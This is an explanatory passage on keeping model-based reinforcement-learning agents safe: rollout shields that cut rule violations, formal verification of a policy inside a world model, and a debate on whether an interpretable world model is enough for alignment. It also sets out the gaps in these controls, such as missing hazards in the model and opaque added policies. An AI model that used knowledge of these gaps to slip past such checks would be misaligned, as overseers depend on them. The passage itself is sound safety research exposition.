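The shield reduced violations in every game without a noticeable loss of score, but it came nowhere near eliminating them. In Enduro, Rainbow, a different kind of agent with no shield, had fewer violations (108,000). The counts cover all of training, including the early period when the cost predictor and the second policy had learned almost nothing, so they don't measure how often a finished agent would break the rules. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) applies the method to continuous environments.

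A shield helps explain some decisions. If 30 of the 512 rollouts end in a crash and the model is readable, a person can watch those crashes and see why the agent didn't take the proposed action. The shield doesn't explain why that action was proposed or why the second policy chose its replacement. In this design, the shield also adds a policy and two critics that nobody has interpreted.

The check requires $512 \times 15 = 7{,}680$ steps of the dynamics model per action. MuZero would run a 50-simulation search at every imagined step, so the same check would require 384,000 simulations for one Atari move.

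### Proving a policy safe on the model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stronger check that combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, or at least bound the probability that it does.

In a small world, a verifier can check whether a policy is safe without interpreting the heads. Suppose the robot's building has 1,000 possible states, one of which is a pit, and the robot always takes the same action in the same state. The verifier can run the policy once in each state, record the next state the dynamics model predicts, and work backwards from the pit to mark every state that leads there. If the starting state isn't marked, the robot will never fall in. This method checks every state in the building, whereas a shield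 with 512 rollouts only estimates the risk from one state.

Go has far too many positions for this method. A verifier would have to prove something about the policy's output for huge sets of positions at once, which is very difficult for large networks. The developer could instead verify each action or plan just before the agent carries it out, but an action can be safe now and still lead to a state where no safe action remains.

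The proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out a slippery patch beside the pit, the proof still holds in the model, but the robot can fall in. Two robots that stay out of the pit would receive the same certificate even if one turns right for the prize and the other turns right at every junction.

### Whether a readable world model is enough

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay about future AI systems with general abilities, argues that tools for reading and editing an AI's world model would be enough to align the AI robustly with what people want, even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

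People care about abstract things that are hard to define in terms of camera pixels or other raw inputs. An advanced world model should already contain many of the necessary concepts, so developers who can find them there could use them to state a goal. The essay describes how developers could then retrain the existing AI towards that goal, or keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search procedure by hand.

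The essay argues that world models should be easier to interpret than the rest of an AI. Many other parts have to use the world model, which should push it towards a consistent format, and different learners should arrive at similar concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. Learned habits and values face no such pressure. The essay acknowledges that current language models don't fit this argument well. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention it when asked about Rome.

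Some commenters doubt that a world model will contain the right concepts. It can divide the same world in several ways, so it may contain several rough matches for a concept like human values, or none, depending on how the AI was trained. The author replies that this may be true of human values, but concepts such as accepting correction or doing what a person means should be more definite. That reply depends on the hypothesis that learners converge on the same concepts. Another commenter is optimistic about finding a concept like chairs in the model but pessimistic about finding values, which seems reasonable on the evidence so far.

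Value-related structure may also leak into the world model. The essay raises a version of this problem, since an AI's simulations may draw on its learned habits, which would make the transitions between simulated states opaque. MuZero mixes the two by design, because its dynamics function is trained on the same loss as the value head and the policy prior. Leakage can also go the other way, as in the Sokoban policy network that contained part of a transition model.

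Defenders of separate parts can answer that the separation is still useful. In MuZero or Dreamer, a developer knows which outputs are values, how training updates them, and where the search or the actor's training uses them, even if every part is unreadable. The developer can therefore replace or test one part at a time. But the separation doesn't guarantee that the dynamics model is free of values, whereas a person can confirm that hand-checked transition rules contain none.

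The objection most relevant to MuZero and Dreamer is that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes will behave differently. The author agrees that "having a concept for something doesn't mean caring about it", and explains that the plan is to use the interpreted world model to build a different agent.

Developers who build a new agent this way delete the old heads, so they don't have to explain them. But a policy trained on the readable model is another opaque network. KataGo learned from readable rules and an exact goal, and its network still misjudged rings of stones. A hand-written search needs no new heads, but it has the limits of planning without them.

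The world model also has to be accurate in states the old agent rarely visited. DreamerV3's model of Pong was inaccurate there, and the new policy that Lu and colleagues trained inside it lost almost every point in the real game.

None of this explains a decision that an existing agent has already made, and neither do decomposed values or code-written heads that a developer adds afterwards. The retrained Atari agents, for example, learned to imitate the originals but have new weights. Suppose the old robot turned right because the walls were grey. A new robot with a readable value function might turn right at the same junction because of the prize, which would be the wrong explanation for the old robot's turn.
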